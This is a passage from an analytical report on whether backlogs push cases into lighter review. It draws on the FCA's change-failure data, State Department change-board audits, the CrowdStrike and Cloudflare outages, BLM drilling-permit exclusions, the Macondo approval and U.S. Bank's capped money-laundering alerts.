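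This pressure comes from the board's meeting schedule, so daily meetings would relieve it but more reviewers would not. A backlog adds to it. If 30 requests arrive each week and the board has time for 20, it tells ten engineers a week to come back later, and each has the same reason to look for another route.

Evidence that engineers relabel late changes as emergencies is mostly anecdotal. In the blog post *Emergency Changes*, Joe the IT Guy, who writes for the software vendor SysAid, says the emergency board's approval was often a "rubber stamp" that protected the change manager from blame. He advises approvers to ask what would happen to the business if nobody made the change, because the answer may show that a safer route would do. His advice assumes that some supposed emergencies are not real, but he gives no figures and does not mention missed meetings.

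### A million changes at British financial firms

The FCA asked 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms for figures on the more than one million changes they made to their live systems in 2019. It counted how many changes of each type led to an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The last row of the table is calculated from the FCA's figures and assumes that no change was both major and an emergency.

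| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| All except major and emergency | About 900,000 | About 1.4% |

The fast route did not fail noticeably more often. Emergency changes caused incidents slightly less often than the average change, but the average includes major changes, which fail most. Compared with other non-major changes, emergency changes did slightly worse. Neither gap is strong evidence, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about 33 incidents among 33,000 changes, which could well be chance. The FCA also reports over 13,767 incidents caused by changes in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, which would put the overall rate anywhere from 1.4% to 2%.

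The FCA warns that the figure for emergency changes may be too low because an incident may already have been open when staff made the change. If a bank's payment system is down and a hurried repair makes the fault worse, staff may record the new problem under the existing incident. If half of all emergency changes responded to an open incident, and staff never opened a second one, the 1.5% would come entirely from the other half, whose true rate would be 3%. If the changes made during incidents failed equally often, emergency changes as a whole would fail about twice as often as ordinary ones. The FCA also suggests a more favourable explanation, that staff take particular care in an emergency.

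Even an accurate failure rate for emergency changes would not show how many failures the shortened review causes, because emergency changes may differ from normal ones in size and difficulty. Restoring an old setting, for example, is probably safer than adding a new feature. A fair comparison would need similar changes from both routes.

Major changes got the most scrutiny and failed more than twice as often as the average. Firms class changes as major because they expect trouble, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the scrutiny was useless. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. The gap suggests that firms' classification picked out riskier changes, but it is less clear whether their boards made those changes any safer. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms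 the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggests that many boards may work more like "flight control", deciding when each change goes ahead rather than whether it is safe. DORA's surveys give similar evidence, with the limitations described earlier.

### Why some firms declare more emergencies

Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. In a 2018 pilot with four firms, the average was 7.5%. Staff at the firms with high shares may have learned to use the emergency route to avoid the queue. But the FCA does not report how long changes waited for approval at each firm, so its figures cannot show whether firms with longer queues had a higher share of emergency changes.

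The FCA did find that firms relying less on outdated systems declared fewer emergencies and that their emergency changes were more likely to succeed. Suppose two firms each make 10,000 changes a year, and every outage needs one emergency repair. If the firm with modern systems has 300 outages and the other has 2,000, their emergency shares are 3% and 20%, even though neither has relabelled ordinary changes as emergencies.

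Differing definitions may also explain some of the spread. The FCA's glossary gives a security patch as an example of an emergency change. A firm that classes every security patch as an emergency will report far more emergency changes than one that installs most patches on a monthly schedule.

Old systems could also produce a misleading link between queues and emergencies. The FCA says that changes to these systems need substantial testing and oversight, which would lengthen the approval queue, and the systems break more often, which would cause more emergencies. A comparison between firms could then show long queues alongside many emergencies even if the queues caused none of them.

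Studying one firm over time would avoid most of this problem, because its systems change little from week to week. Researchers could count emergency changes logged without reference to an open incident or security flaw, and check whether they cluster just after the board's submission deadline or rise with the number of requests waiting. The FCA obtained complete logs for a year from four additional firms, which might support such a test, but it does not report one.

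### Missed deadlines at the State Department

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of State’s Information Technology Configuration Control Board* (2017) examines a single organisation with long delays. The board approves changes that affect the whole department. The accounting firm Kearney & Company carried out the audit and sampled 78 of the 381 change requests that were active before the board in the year to September 2016.

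Whoever submits a request marks it as routine, expedited or emergency. Emergencies involve unforeseen events that affect the department's systems. A request counts as expedited if it cannot wait for the board's routine process, so more requests qualify as that process slows, even if everyone applies the rule honestly.

The board's target was 20 days for a routine request, six for an expedited one and four for an emergency. The auditors checked the timing of 65 requests and found that 38 (58%) missed the overall deadline or the deadline for at least one stage. The 41 completed routine requests took 50 days on average, and one technical review was 896 days late.

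Submitters had a good reason to mark requests as expedited, but the sample contained only two expedited or emergency requests, one of which lacked the required approval of its priority status. In the auditors' survey, 11 of the 48 submitters who replied said they had submitted at least one expedited request that year. Two requests are too few to compare failure rates, and the audit did not count outages by route. It offers little sign that delay pushed many requests onto the fast route.

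Much of the missing review was on the routine route instead. Twenty technical reviewers each have 14 days to check one aspect of a request, such as privacy or network capacity. If a reviewer does not respond in time, the software records a "default proceed" and the request can move on, so a routine request could in theory pass this stage without any reviewer looking at it. Expedited and emergency requests have a stricter minimum of seven completed reviews, including IT security and privacy.

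Of the 54 requests that got through technical review, 42 had at least one default. The auditors' counts for each reviewer add up to 165 defaults, or about 15% of the 1,080 reviews that 20 people would have completed without defaults. Two reviewers, who covered overseas posts and IT modernisation, accounted for 75 of them. The privacy reviewer never defaulted and the IT security reviewer defaulted once, so most of the skipped checks were not the ones that guard against attacks. Some were still important, since the reviewer for accreditation and contingency planning defaulted 13 times.

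The board's managers said that a default meant the reviewer had used the full time and found no reason to object. Several reviewers told the auditors that they had done no review. The State Department Office of Inspector General recommended abolishing defaults, and the managers refused because this would slow the process. The inspectors replied that if reviewers were already checking every request, recording an approval should take no longer.

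Some reviewers responded to the same time limit in the opposite way, by placing a "stop" on every request as soon as it arrived, which gave them unlimited time. The rules allowed them to ask for an extension, but the auditors found that nobody had done so in any of the 54 cases. A time limit can thus lead to less checking or more delay, depending on whether silence counts as approval, as it did in this department.

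After technical review, 23 voters decide on each request, which needs 12 votes to pass. The auditors concluded that the voters had never rejected a request. One voter said he would never reject another bureau's request because that bureau might someday reject his, and another voted on requests as soon as they arrived, without reading them. Voting took less than a day on average. The auditors also found no test records for 49 of the 78 requests, although staff elsewhere in the department may have tested some of them. In one case, the board approved a device before testing was complete, and the device interfered with products already on the network.

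These failures are consistent with reviewers being overloaded, but the audit gives little direct evidence of overload. One reviewer said he lacked the time to examine amendments (small revisions to earlier requests), so he answered none of them, and the amendments could go ahead without his answer. Still, 381 active requests a year is only about three every two working days. Many reviewers and voters had other duties, so even this may have been too many, but the auditors did not measure their workload. The auditors blamed weak management, including unclear authority, missing training and a failure to monitor progress.

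### The right tier without the tests

Embassies have their own boards for changes that affect only the local network. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of State's Local Configuration Control Boards* (2019) covers four, in The Hague, Tel Aviv, Seoul and Dhaka. The inspectors found no downgrades, because all 236 changes they reviewed were of a kind that a local board was allowed to approve. But the boards had not tested any of the 83 changes the inspectors examined in detail, or documented any analysis of their effect on security.

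Local staff said they lacked the tools, the expertise or the people to run tests. One security officer said help from headquarters could take six to eight months, which was too long for his post. A queue at headquarters therefore removed a check at the embassy, though each case stayed in the correct tier. Some boards compensated by choosing only products from large, well-known vendors, because other people were more likely to have found and reported those products' weaknesses.

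One embassy's board approved 33 changes in a single day, 77% of its approvals over six years. Staff had made these changes without the board's formal approval, and the board approved them retrospectively after a security officer discovered them. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have seen that the board had approved every change, but not that these approvals came afterwards.

### CrowdStrike's configuration route

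On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates to its sensor, the program that watches each computer for attacks. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor, installs them on its own machines, and then releases them to early adopters before everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

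The other route carries "Rapid Response Content", files that tell the sensor which patterns of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike designed this route to respond to new threats at "operational speed". A program called the Content Validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release the files in stages, and customers could not hold them back as they could with new versions of the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of file that had 21 fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the first releases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the files sent on 19 July contained a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of its list and crashed the computer.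 The validator missed the fault because it was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and ten days later about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. The company says it released the file without more testing because a stress test in March had succeeded, it trusted the validator, and earlier files of the same type had worked. But the earlier files all had wildcards in the 21st field, so their success could not have revealed this fault. Those releases reassured CrowdStrike's staff much as safe returns from earlier flights had reassured NASA's engineers.

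A standing design choice explains the light review better than throughput pressure does. CrowdStrike had built the route for speed long before, to keep up with attackers. It released the file "as part of regular operations", and neither of its accounts mentions a backlog or a decision to skip a step that week. That omission is only moderate evidence, because a company might not publish complaints about its own staffing. The remedies also fit this explanation. CrowdStrike now tests each new file, releases it in stages and lets customers decide when to take it, but it did not say that it needed more reviewers.

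The update also bypassed the customers' own review. The IIA's *IT Change Management*, a guide from a professional body for internal auditors, warns that many vendors now install updates automatically, possibly outside a customer's schedule for changes. A bank with a careful change board could still have received the file without the board ever seeing a request.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a "feature file" used by the system that manages traffic from bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file spread to every machine in the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and caused the software to fail (Cloudflare, quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Traces November 18 Outage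 to Bot Management Feature File Error*, the failures at first came and went every five minutes, depending on whether good or bad versions of the file were spreading.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a queue of changes led anyone to cut a review short. A database query generated the file, and its route took it to every machine regardless of its contents. Cloudflare later wrote that releasing configuration changes gradually had taken significant effort from each team and that teams had not done it consistently. That is a kind of workload pressure, because a busy team has a reason to avoid the more laborious method. But the pressure came from a lasting feature of the company's tools, and the accounts do not link it to any surge in work.

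The second outage came 17 days later and is harder to classify. Cloudflare was changing its configuration to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers first enlarged a memory buffer and released this change in phases. According to the news site Red Hot Cyber, they then found that an internal testing tool did not work with the larger buffer. They judged that the tool did not matter for real traffic and disabled it through the global configuration system, which reaches all of Cloudflare's machines within seconds. This second change put an older part of the network into an error state. Converge Digest reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

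The engineers were in a hurry, since attackers could exploit the flaw until it was fixed. But urgency alone doesn't explain why they used the fast route for a change they thought was harmless, because they released the larger buffer gradually under the same pressure. Their mistake was partly to misjudge the change's risk, and it caused so much damage because the company still had a route that sent a change everywhere at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* makes a similar point, calling the change seemingly innocent but global. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually by default, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

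### Failure rate and reach

These outages became known because they were large, so they cannot show how often fast routes fail. Estimating that would require counting the uneventful releases too. The outages do show why a failure rate like the FCA's can leave out most of the harm from a fast route.

A fast route can do more damage than a staged one even if both have the same failure rate. Suppose that 1.5% of releases are faulty on each route. The fast route sends each release to every machine. The staged route starts with 1% of machines, and 80% of faults show up there before the release goes further. A faulty release on the staged route then reaches, on average, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21% of machines. On the fast route it reaches nearly five times as many. Staging has a larger advantage for faults that crash a machine at once, as CrowdStrike's did, because nearly all of them would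 show up in the first stage.

The FCA collected data on the severity and duration of incidents, but it compared emergency changes with other changes only by the number of incidents. An emergency change that took down a bank's payments for a day would therefore count the same as one that slowed an internal website for ten minutes.

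## Who lowers the tier, and why? Evidence from permitting

A permit can receive a lower level of review because legislators wrote a lighter route into law, because an agency's headquarters interpreted that law to cover it, or because the officer handling the file used the lighter route when the permit did not qualify. A backlog puts the most pressure on the officer and on the managers responsible for the queue, while legislators are more likely to be pursuing a policy, such as producing more energy. These influences are easier to separate in American environmental review, because legislators, agencies and officers all have to put their decisions in writing.

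Two cases from the oil and gas industry are especially well documented. In 2005 Congress created a lighter review route for drilling on federal land, and auditors later examined how officers used it. In 2009 a different agency used an exclusion it had written in the 1980s to approve BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico's Macondo well, which blew out the following year.

### What each level of review requires

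NEPA, the US law on environmental review, requires agencies to take a "hard look" at the effects of their decisions, but it does not tell them what to decide. An agency may approve a damaging project as long as it has examined and disclosed the damage. Moving a project to a lower level of review therefore mainly reduces what the agency and the public know about it.

An agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, the fullest review, when a project is likely to affect the environment significantly. It publishes a draft, invites public comments, answers them in a final version and then issues a record of its decision. It must also compare the project with a reasonable range of alternatives.

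If an agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that also considers alternatives. The assessment leads to either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full statement. The public has less opportunity to comment on an assessment than on a full statement. Kristina Alexander, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, notes in *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011) that the comment period may open only after the agency has finished the assessment.

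Under a categorical exclusion, such as the one for putting up snow fences, the officer checks for "extraordinary circumstances", such as an endangered species or a historic site nearby, instead of studying the project's effects in detail. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has a checklist of 12 such circumstances. If any of them applies, the project needs a fuller review. This check matters because a category that is harmless on average can still contain a few harmful projects.

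Agencies can also rely on earlier, broader reviews. The Bureau of Land Management's *Energy Policy Act Section 390 Categorical Exclusion Policy Revision* (2010) gives the example of a company that wants to drill 16 wells in a gas field where the agency has already studied the effects of drilling 2,000. If the earlier study covers the relevant impacts, the officer can record that on a worksheet and approve the wells without a new assessment. The recorded level of review therefore does not show whether a short file rests on a thorough study or on very little.

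### A light route written by Congress

A company that leases federal land for oil or gas needs a drilling permit from the BLM. Before 2005, none of the agency's exclusions specifically covered these permits, so officers relied on an assessment, an impact statement or a worksheet pointing to an earlier assessment or statement. Section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 added five exclusions for oil and gas, partly to speed up production.

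The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted how often Bureau of Land Management field offices used these exclusions. The figures below, from its *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009), combine drilling permits and other approvals. GAO warns that the offices sometimes recorded the wrong type of exclusion.

| What the exclusion covers | Uses, fiscal years 2006–2008 |
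|---|---|
| Disturbing less than 5 acres, on a lease with no more than 150 disturbed acres, after an earlier site-specific review | 1,217 |
| Drilling at a site where drilling has taken place in the past five years | 1,396 |
| Drilling in a developed field, if a land use plan or environmental document from the past five years treated drilling there as foreseeable | 3,946 |
| Laying a pipeline in a corridor that the agency approved in the past five years | 167 |
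| Maintaining a minor activity | 171 |

Of the 6,897 uses, 6,087 were drilling permits, about 28% of all the permits the BLM approved in those years. Three offices, in Wyoming, New Mexico and Utah, issued almost two-thirds of the excluded permits.

Many of these permits were downgraded by the definition used here, because they received less review than they would have before 2005. But this was not boundary drift, since Congress decided on the change and published it.

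Congress wrote in Section 390 that the exclusions apply as a "rebuttable presumption", but did not specify what would rebut it. About two months after the law passed, the BLM's headquarters told officers in an internal memorandum to use an exclusion whenever a project met the conditions, and did not require them to check for extraordinary circumstances. Officials reasoned that ordinary exclusions must cover only actions without significant effects, whereas Congress had attached no such condition to these five.

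Officers still had to visit each proposed drilling site and comply with the laws on endangered species and historic places, and they could attach conditions to a permit. But they no longer had to consider the combined effects of many small projects. Fifty roads, for example, could break up an animal's habitat even if each one did little harm. An official in Pinedale, Wyoming, told GAO that his office would normally have needed an additional analysis of cumulative effects before adding wells to one of its fields, because the well sites were close together. With the exclusions, it could approve the wells and their roads one at a time without that analysis.

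### What the auditors found in the files

GAO randomly sampled 215 decision documents from the 26 field offices that had used the exclusions, then questioned staff about problems it found. It found officers departing from the agency's guidance in 85% of the sampled offices, which shows that errors were widespread. The sample was not designed to show how common each error was across all 6,897 uses.

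Offices broke the law itself in six ways. The drilling exclusions cover "an oil or gas well", in the singular, but 11 offices used a single document to approve several wells, 30 times in all. One Colorado office approved eight wells that way. Offices also used these exclusions for things other than oil and gas wells, such as wells to store water. GAO found seven such uses in its sample and more than 140 others in the offices' own records.

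Some projects failed the conditions more plainly. Five approvals relied on the exclusion for recently drilled sites when nobody had drilled there. Two wells and a pipeline went ahead after the five-year limit had expired, and the pipeline's corridor, which dated from 1994, was eight years too old. GAO also found four improper uses of the maintenance exclusion, including two for drilling gas storage wells. Another well was in a supposedly studied field that had no environmental document.

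Breaches of the agency's guidance were more common. In 95 instances, officers left out the required deadline for drilling to begin. In 17 offices, the documents did not contain enough information for GAO to tell whether the exclusion applied, and so whether the project belonged in the lower tier.

Many of these mistakes probably did not change which wells were drilled, because an office that approved eight wells on one site with one document could often have approved them with eight. GAO considered other cases more serious because some groups of wells might have required an assessment or a full impact statement if officers had considered them together. BLM officials thought they would have approved the projects anyway. GAO accepted that this was likely, but noted that BLM might have chosen different locations or conditions and that the public would have known more.

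GAO also found 21 instances in three offices where officers had checked for extraordinary circumstances although headquarters had told them not to. GAO counted these as noncompliance, so a tally of all breaches would have included some officers who reviewed too much as well as those who reviewed too little.

### Confusion, templates and a missing count

GAO found no sign that staff had deliberately evaded the law. It described the breaches as apparently honest mistakes by people applying a new law with changing guidance. Headquarters had given few examples of what each exclusion covered, so some offices wrote their own templates, which varied widely and sometimes contained errors. In Bakersfield, California, officers copied a recent decision and replaced the project details, so any misreading of the law in the old decision was repeated in the new one.

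This copying resembles what Snook called practical drift, in which people come to follow their colleagues' example instead of the rulebook. But the BLM's officers had no settled correct practice to drift away from, because the law was new and some offices misread it from the start.

Headquarters was poorly placed to notice. It did not check how field offices used the exclusions. Staff there told GAO that they had wanted to include this in a yearly policy review but lacked the resources. Headquarters also counted only 5,748 uses, 1,149 fewer than GAO did, mainly because many offices had counted a document covering several wells as one use. The national total therefore left out about one use in six and understated the share of permits on the light route, largely because of the same practice that broke the law.

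The public had even less information. The BLM posted a notice of each drilling application for 30 days, but it did not have to disclose that it had used a section 390 exclusion to approve one.

### Did a backlog push permits down?

The BLM had a backlog of drilling permits. When GAO asked how officers used the time the exclusions saved, officials said many offices had used it to process waiting applications. Some added that they might spend more time on environmental inspections now that demand for new wells had fallen.

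So the lower tier helped to relieve the queue, but this does not show that the queue led officers to use it. GAO's figures for each office are three-year totals, which cannot show whether use rose when more applications were waiting. Officials gave other reasons for the differences between offices. An office could use the main drilling exclusion only if it had a recent enough environmental document. Farmington, New Mexico, which used the exclusions for 1,389 permits, had such a document until September 2008. After that, its share of excluded permits should have dropped even if its officers and queue had stayed the same.

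Managers also differed in how comfortable they were with the exclusions. Five of the 30 offices with oil and gas activity used none for drilling permits. Industry representatives complained that some managers were too cautious because they feared lawsuits from environmental groups. According to agency records cited in the later court case, many field office employees found it more expedient to write a new environmental document than to use an exclusion that someone might challenge in court. A busy officer might therefore choose the fuller review to avoid a court challenge later.

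Using an exclusion saved little time per permit, which weakens the idea that overloaded officers had a strong reason to misuse the exclusions. Officials said that specialists such as wildlife biologists and archaeologists did the same analysis with or without an exclusion, but wrote it up in less detail when one was used. Each specialist saved between half an hour and an hour, and the person preparing the final document saved an hour or two, for a total of a few hours on a typical permit.

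If the exclusions saved three hours on each of the 6,087 permits, they saved roughly 18,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person, spread over three years and 25 offices. Over the same period the BLM hired about 200 full-time staff under a programme to speed up oil and gas permitting. Not all of them processed permits, and the exclusions saved more than three hours where a permit would otherwise have needed a detailed assessment. Even so, the new staff probably added far more capacity than the lighter review did.

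On this evidence, Congress lowered the tier for reasons of energy policy, and headquarters lowered it further by dropping the check for extraordinary circumstances. Individual officers then applied the lower tier to projects that did not qualify, mostly out of confusion. The backlog may have made the exclusions more attractive, but GAO's evidence for that comes from officials' statements about time saved.

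### The agency tries to move the line back

In May 2010 the BLM tightened its policy on section 390 exclusions. Officers had to check for extraordinary circumstances before using any of them. They could use the exclusion for recently drilled sites only if an earlier project-level review had covered the location, and they could no longer justify using the exclusion for developed fields with a general land use plan alone.

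The last change affected the most widely used exclusion. A land use plan covers a large area and may only estimate how many wells companies will drill there. The BLM held that such a plan could not replace a study of the particular field.

The agency acted partly because of GAO's report and partly because it had settled a lawsuit over drilling near Nine Mile Canyon in Utah, an area known for its ancient rock art. It went further than GAO had recommended. One BLM official explained that GAO had left some questions to Congress that the agency preferred to deal with itself. In the memorandum, the agency acknowledged that the new policy would mean more reviews and higher costs. BLM's Utah director expected to need more staff time and to process fewer permits.

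The Western Energy Alliance, an oil and gas trade association, sued. In *Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming struck down the three restrictions nationwide, along with similar ones at the Forest Service. The court held that the agencies should have given public notice and invited comments first, because the new policy was a complete reversal that bound the agencies and affected companies' rights. It also found "no path" from the text of section 390 to the restrictions.

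The court did not decide whether the agencies could adopt the same restrictions after a proper public process. According to WyoFile's *Judge Freudenthal rules in favor of categorical exclusions for oil and gas*, a government lawyer argued that Congress never meant for site-specific analysis to be skipped. Without the 2010 policy, he said, the analysis could be left to another level at every stage of review, and nobody would ever study the site.

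In April 2012 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) told field offices to stop applying the three limits (*Rescinding Washington Office Instruction Memorandum 2010-118*, 2012). The ruling also disrupted a less controversial fix. Mark Gaffigan, a GAO director, told Congress in *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (Gaffigan, 2011) that the BLM had been preparing standard decision documents when the court ruled, and that after the ruling an agency official doubted whether the BLM could issue them.

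The BLM had dropped the check for extraordinary circumstances through an internal memorandum, but it could not restore the check the same way. The lawsuit concerned only the 2010 policy, so the court did not consider whether the original instruction should also have gone through public comment. The tier could have stayed low after 2011 even without a backlog, because companies had come to expect the lighter review and went to court to keep it.

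### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 an explosion at the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in nearly 5,000 feet of water, killed 11 people. About 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the regulator and part of the Interior Department, had approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion.

That exclusion was the last in a series of reviews. In April 2007 the MMS completed an impact statement for its five-year national leasing programme and another for a group of lease sales in the Gulf. In October it wrote an assessment for the sale that included BP's site, and found no significant effects that the earlier statements had missed. In 2009 it approved the exploration plan without a new assessment, although this was the first stage that would involve drilling.

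The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees how agencies apply NEPA, reviewed this sequence a few months after the spill. In its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), the council accepted that relying on broader earlier studies was generally proper. It did not judge whether those studies were adequate, partly because lawsuits were pending. Its main criticism was that information did not pass clearly from one stage to the next.

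The officers who applied the exclusion relied on earlier environmental statements and did not analyse a spill at the site. The statement for the national programme assumed that a large platform spill would be about 1,500 barrels, and the one for the Gulf considered spills above 10,000. BP's exploration plan put the worst case for a blowout at 162,000 barrels a day. Staff in another part of the MMS compared this figure with the company's spill clean-up plan, but the figure did not appear in the agency's environmental documents.

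In 2008 the agency had also limited how much information companies had to submit with such plans, including information about what might happen in a blowout. The formal level of review stayed the same, but reviewers were entitled to less information. The MMS's successor withdrew this limit in June 2010.

### An exclusion older than most deepwater drilling

In 1981 and 1986, the MMS established the exclusions it later used for Macondo. Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. More than nine-tenths of these wells may therefore have come after the exclusions, and drilling technology changed substantially in the 1990s. The Council on Environmental Quality recommended that the agency reconsider whether the exclusions still made sense.

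As a safeguard, the rule did not cover plans in "relatively untested deepwater" or those using "new or unusual technology", and members of the public who wrote to the Council pointed to these exceptions. But "relatively untested" covers less as drilling continues. After thousands of wells, an officer could reasonably decide that deep water was no longer untested, even if drilling there remained more dangerous than the shallower drilling common when the rule was written. Alexander concludes that the MMS appears to have followed its own procedure, but notes that no court had examined whether the procedure was lawful or whether an exception applied.

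As the mix of cases changed, riskier projects came to fit within a category that the agency had judged harmless in the 1980s, which concealed a fall in protection. This could happen without any officer misclassifying the plan or any change to the wording of the category's boundary.

The agency had little warning from its own experience. In 2000 it reported that no major blowout had occurred in the Gulf's deep water, where companies had drilled 901 wells by 1995. If the true chance of a disaster like Macondo was one in 3,754 per well, based on the number of deepwater wells drilled by 2010, the chance of seeing none in the first 901 would have been about 79%. The clean record was therefore weak evidence that the danger was absent.

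The same 2000 study described how hard it would be to stop a deepwater blowout, which could take up to 120 days, and recommended more research. The agency decided it did not need the results before approving individual projects. Some of the research appeared in the following years, but the 2007 reviews did not refer to several of those studies.

A higher tier might not have prevented the blowout, and the Council's review does not suggest that it would have. An environmental assessment in 2009 could have relied on the same 2007 statements and repeated their small spill estimates. But it might also have led someone to ask why BP's figure was so much larger, which could have improved preparation for a spill.

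### Was the 30-day limit to blame?

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act gives the agency at most 30 days to approve or reject an exploration plan. The Council and the Interior Department recognised that the deadline could prevent a fuller review in some cases, and the government asked Congress to allow more time.

The Council also pointed out that the agency might have discretion over when the 30 days begin, because the period starts when a plan is complete and the agency could require more information before treating it as complete. It urged the agency to use this flexibility consistently in future. The review did not find that officials handling the Macondo plan had considered delaying the start and decided against it, so although they may have had room to take longer, the review does not show why they did not.

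Regional differences are better evidence that the 30-day limit was not the whole explanation. The exclusion for exploration plans applied in the central and western Gulf. Alexander writes that the same project would probably have received more scrutiny elsewhere, including in the eastern Gulf. The agency's summary listed an environmental assessment as the usual review for an exploration plan. In an article for *Ecology Law Quarterly*, Lopez likewise describes the exclusion as specific to the Gulf. The 30-day limit came from a law covering the whole outer continental shelf, so it cannot explain why plans in one region received less review than plans in another.

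The 30-day limit may have mattered more in the central and western Gulf because the agency handled more plans there. An office that could assess any one plan in 30 days may be unable to assess ten that arrive in the same month. The Council's review gives no figures for staffing or waiting plans, so it cannot show whether this happened. It lists four drilling permits for Macondo, all approved under an exclusion. The agency approved the first in nine days, the second in four and the last two on the day it received them. The final approval came five days before the explosion. The later applications revised earlier approvals. These times suggest that waiting was not a problem for this well, but they do not show how carefully anyone read the applications.

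The clearest cause is that the agency decided in the 1980s to exclude such plans and failed to revisit that decision as drilling moved into deeper water. The deadline gave the agency a reason to keep the exclusion. Neither source provides evidence that a backlog led officials to apply it.

After the Council's review, the agency that replaced the MMS said it would stop using the exclusion in the Gulf until it had reconsidered it. The agency expected to prepare an environmental assessment for each deepwater exploration plan for the foreseeable future, which would require more resources. One bill in Congress would have extended the 30-day limit to 90 days. Without more time or staff, the return to fuller review would have made a backlog more likely.

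## What harm passes when fewer cases are reviewed? Evidence from banks, courts and chemical safety

An office that reviews fewer cases usually knows how many hours it saved but rarely what it missed, because nobody examines the cases it let through. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, is an exception. For about five years its staff investigated samples of activity that the bank's own limits had excluded from review, and the bank later had to search old transactions for anything it had overlooked. In the federal appeals courts, a surge in immigration cases let a researcher measure how a heavier workload changed the results of unrelated cases.

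### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that transactions worth $5,000 or more involve crime. Software flags unusual transactions, and investigators look into the alerts. In 2018 the Justice Department and U.S. Bancorp, the parent company of U.S. Bank, agreed on a statement of facts describing how the bank decided which transactions a person would see.

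The bank began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. Each month, one part of the program scored every transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the program to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than investigating every transaction above a chosen score. Although the bank was growing, it cut the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

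Staff justified the cuts by saying that investigators' time was better spent on the second part of the system, 22 rules that were more likely to find suspicious activity. This was a reasonable argument for a smaller top tier. But the bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts, and recorded no reason in its minutes. For some rules on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report flagged over 57,000 customers, some perhaps more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

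As early as 2005, staff wrote that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. For much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that the bank expected to file 47% more reports that year than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

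A new officer took over the programme in 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of score-based alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a fixed score that looked risk-based but that they had chosen to reproduce the old limit, so the system went on producing roughly 500 alerts a month. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

### Testing just below the line

From at least 2007 the bank checked its caps through what banks call below-threshold testing. Investigators took a sample of the alerts that fell just outside the limits and examined them as they would any other alert. The share that led to a suspicious activity report indicated how much reportable activity lay just outside the limits.

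By October 2009 staff had tested 47 items and filed reports on 17, or 36%, though the officer's memo gave the figure as 26%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told him that the four rules tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, put the overall average for that year at 50% in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

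A test at the line gives a manager the figure needed to set a threshold. If half of the reviews just below the line uncover something reportable, the formula given earlier justifies leaving the line in place only if the harm from a missed report is less than twice the cost of a review, including delays. For example, if a review cost $500 in all, each missed report would have to do less than $1,000 of harm. Nobody knows how much harm a missed report does, since a report records a suspicion and some suspicious transactions are innocent.

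Some members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, a majority of the customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who proposed this explanation admitted that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The explanation also ignored the delay before customers who did cross the threshold were reviewed.

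According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this reason out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the level of monitoring on the number of staff. In 2013 the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

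U.S. Bank faced the pressure that people describe when they argue that backlogs erode classification. Its staff knew where the cutoff for review was, why it was there and roughly what it missed, and unlike NASA's engineers, they did not come to believe that the risk was acceptable.

### What the bank found when it looked again

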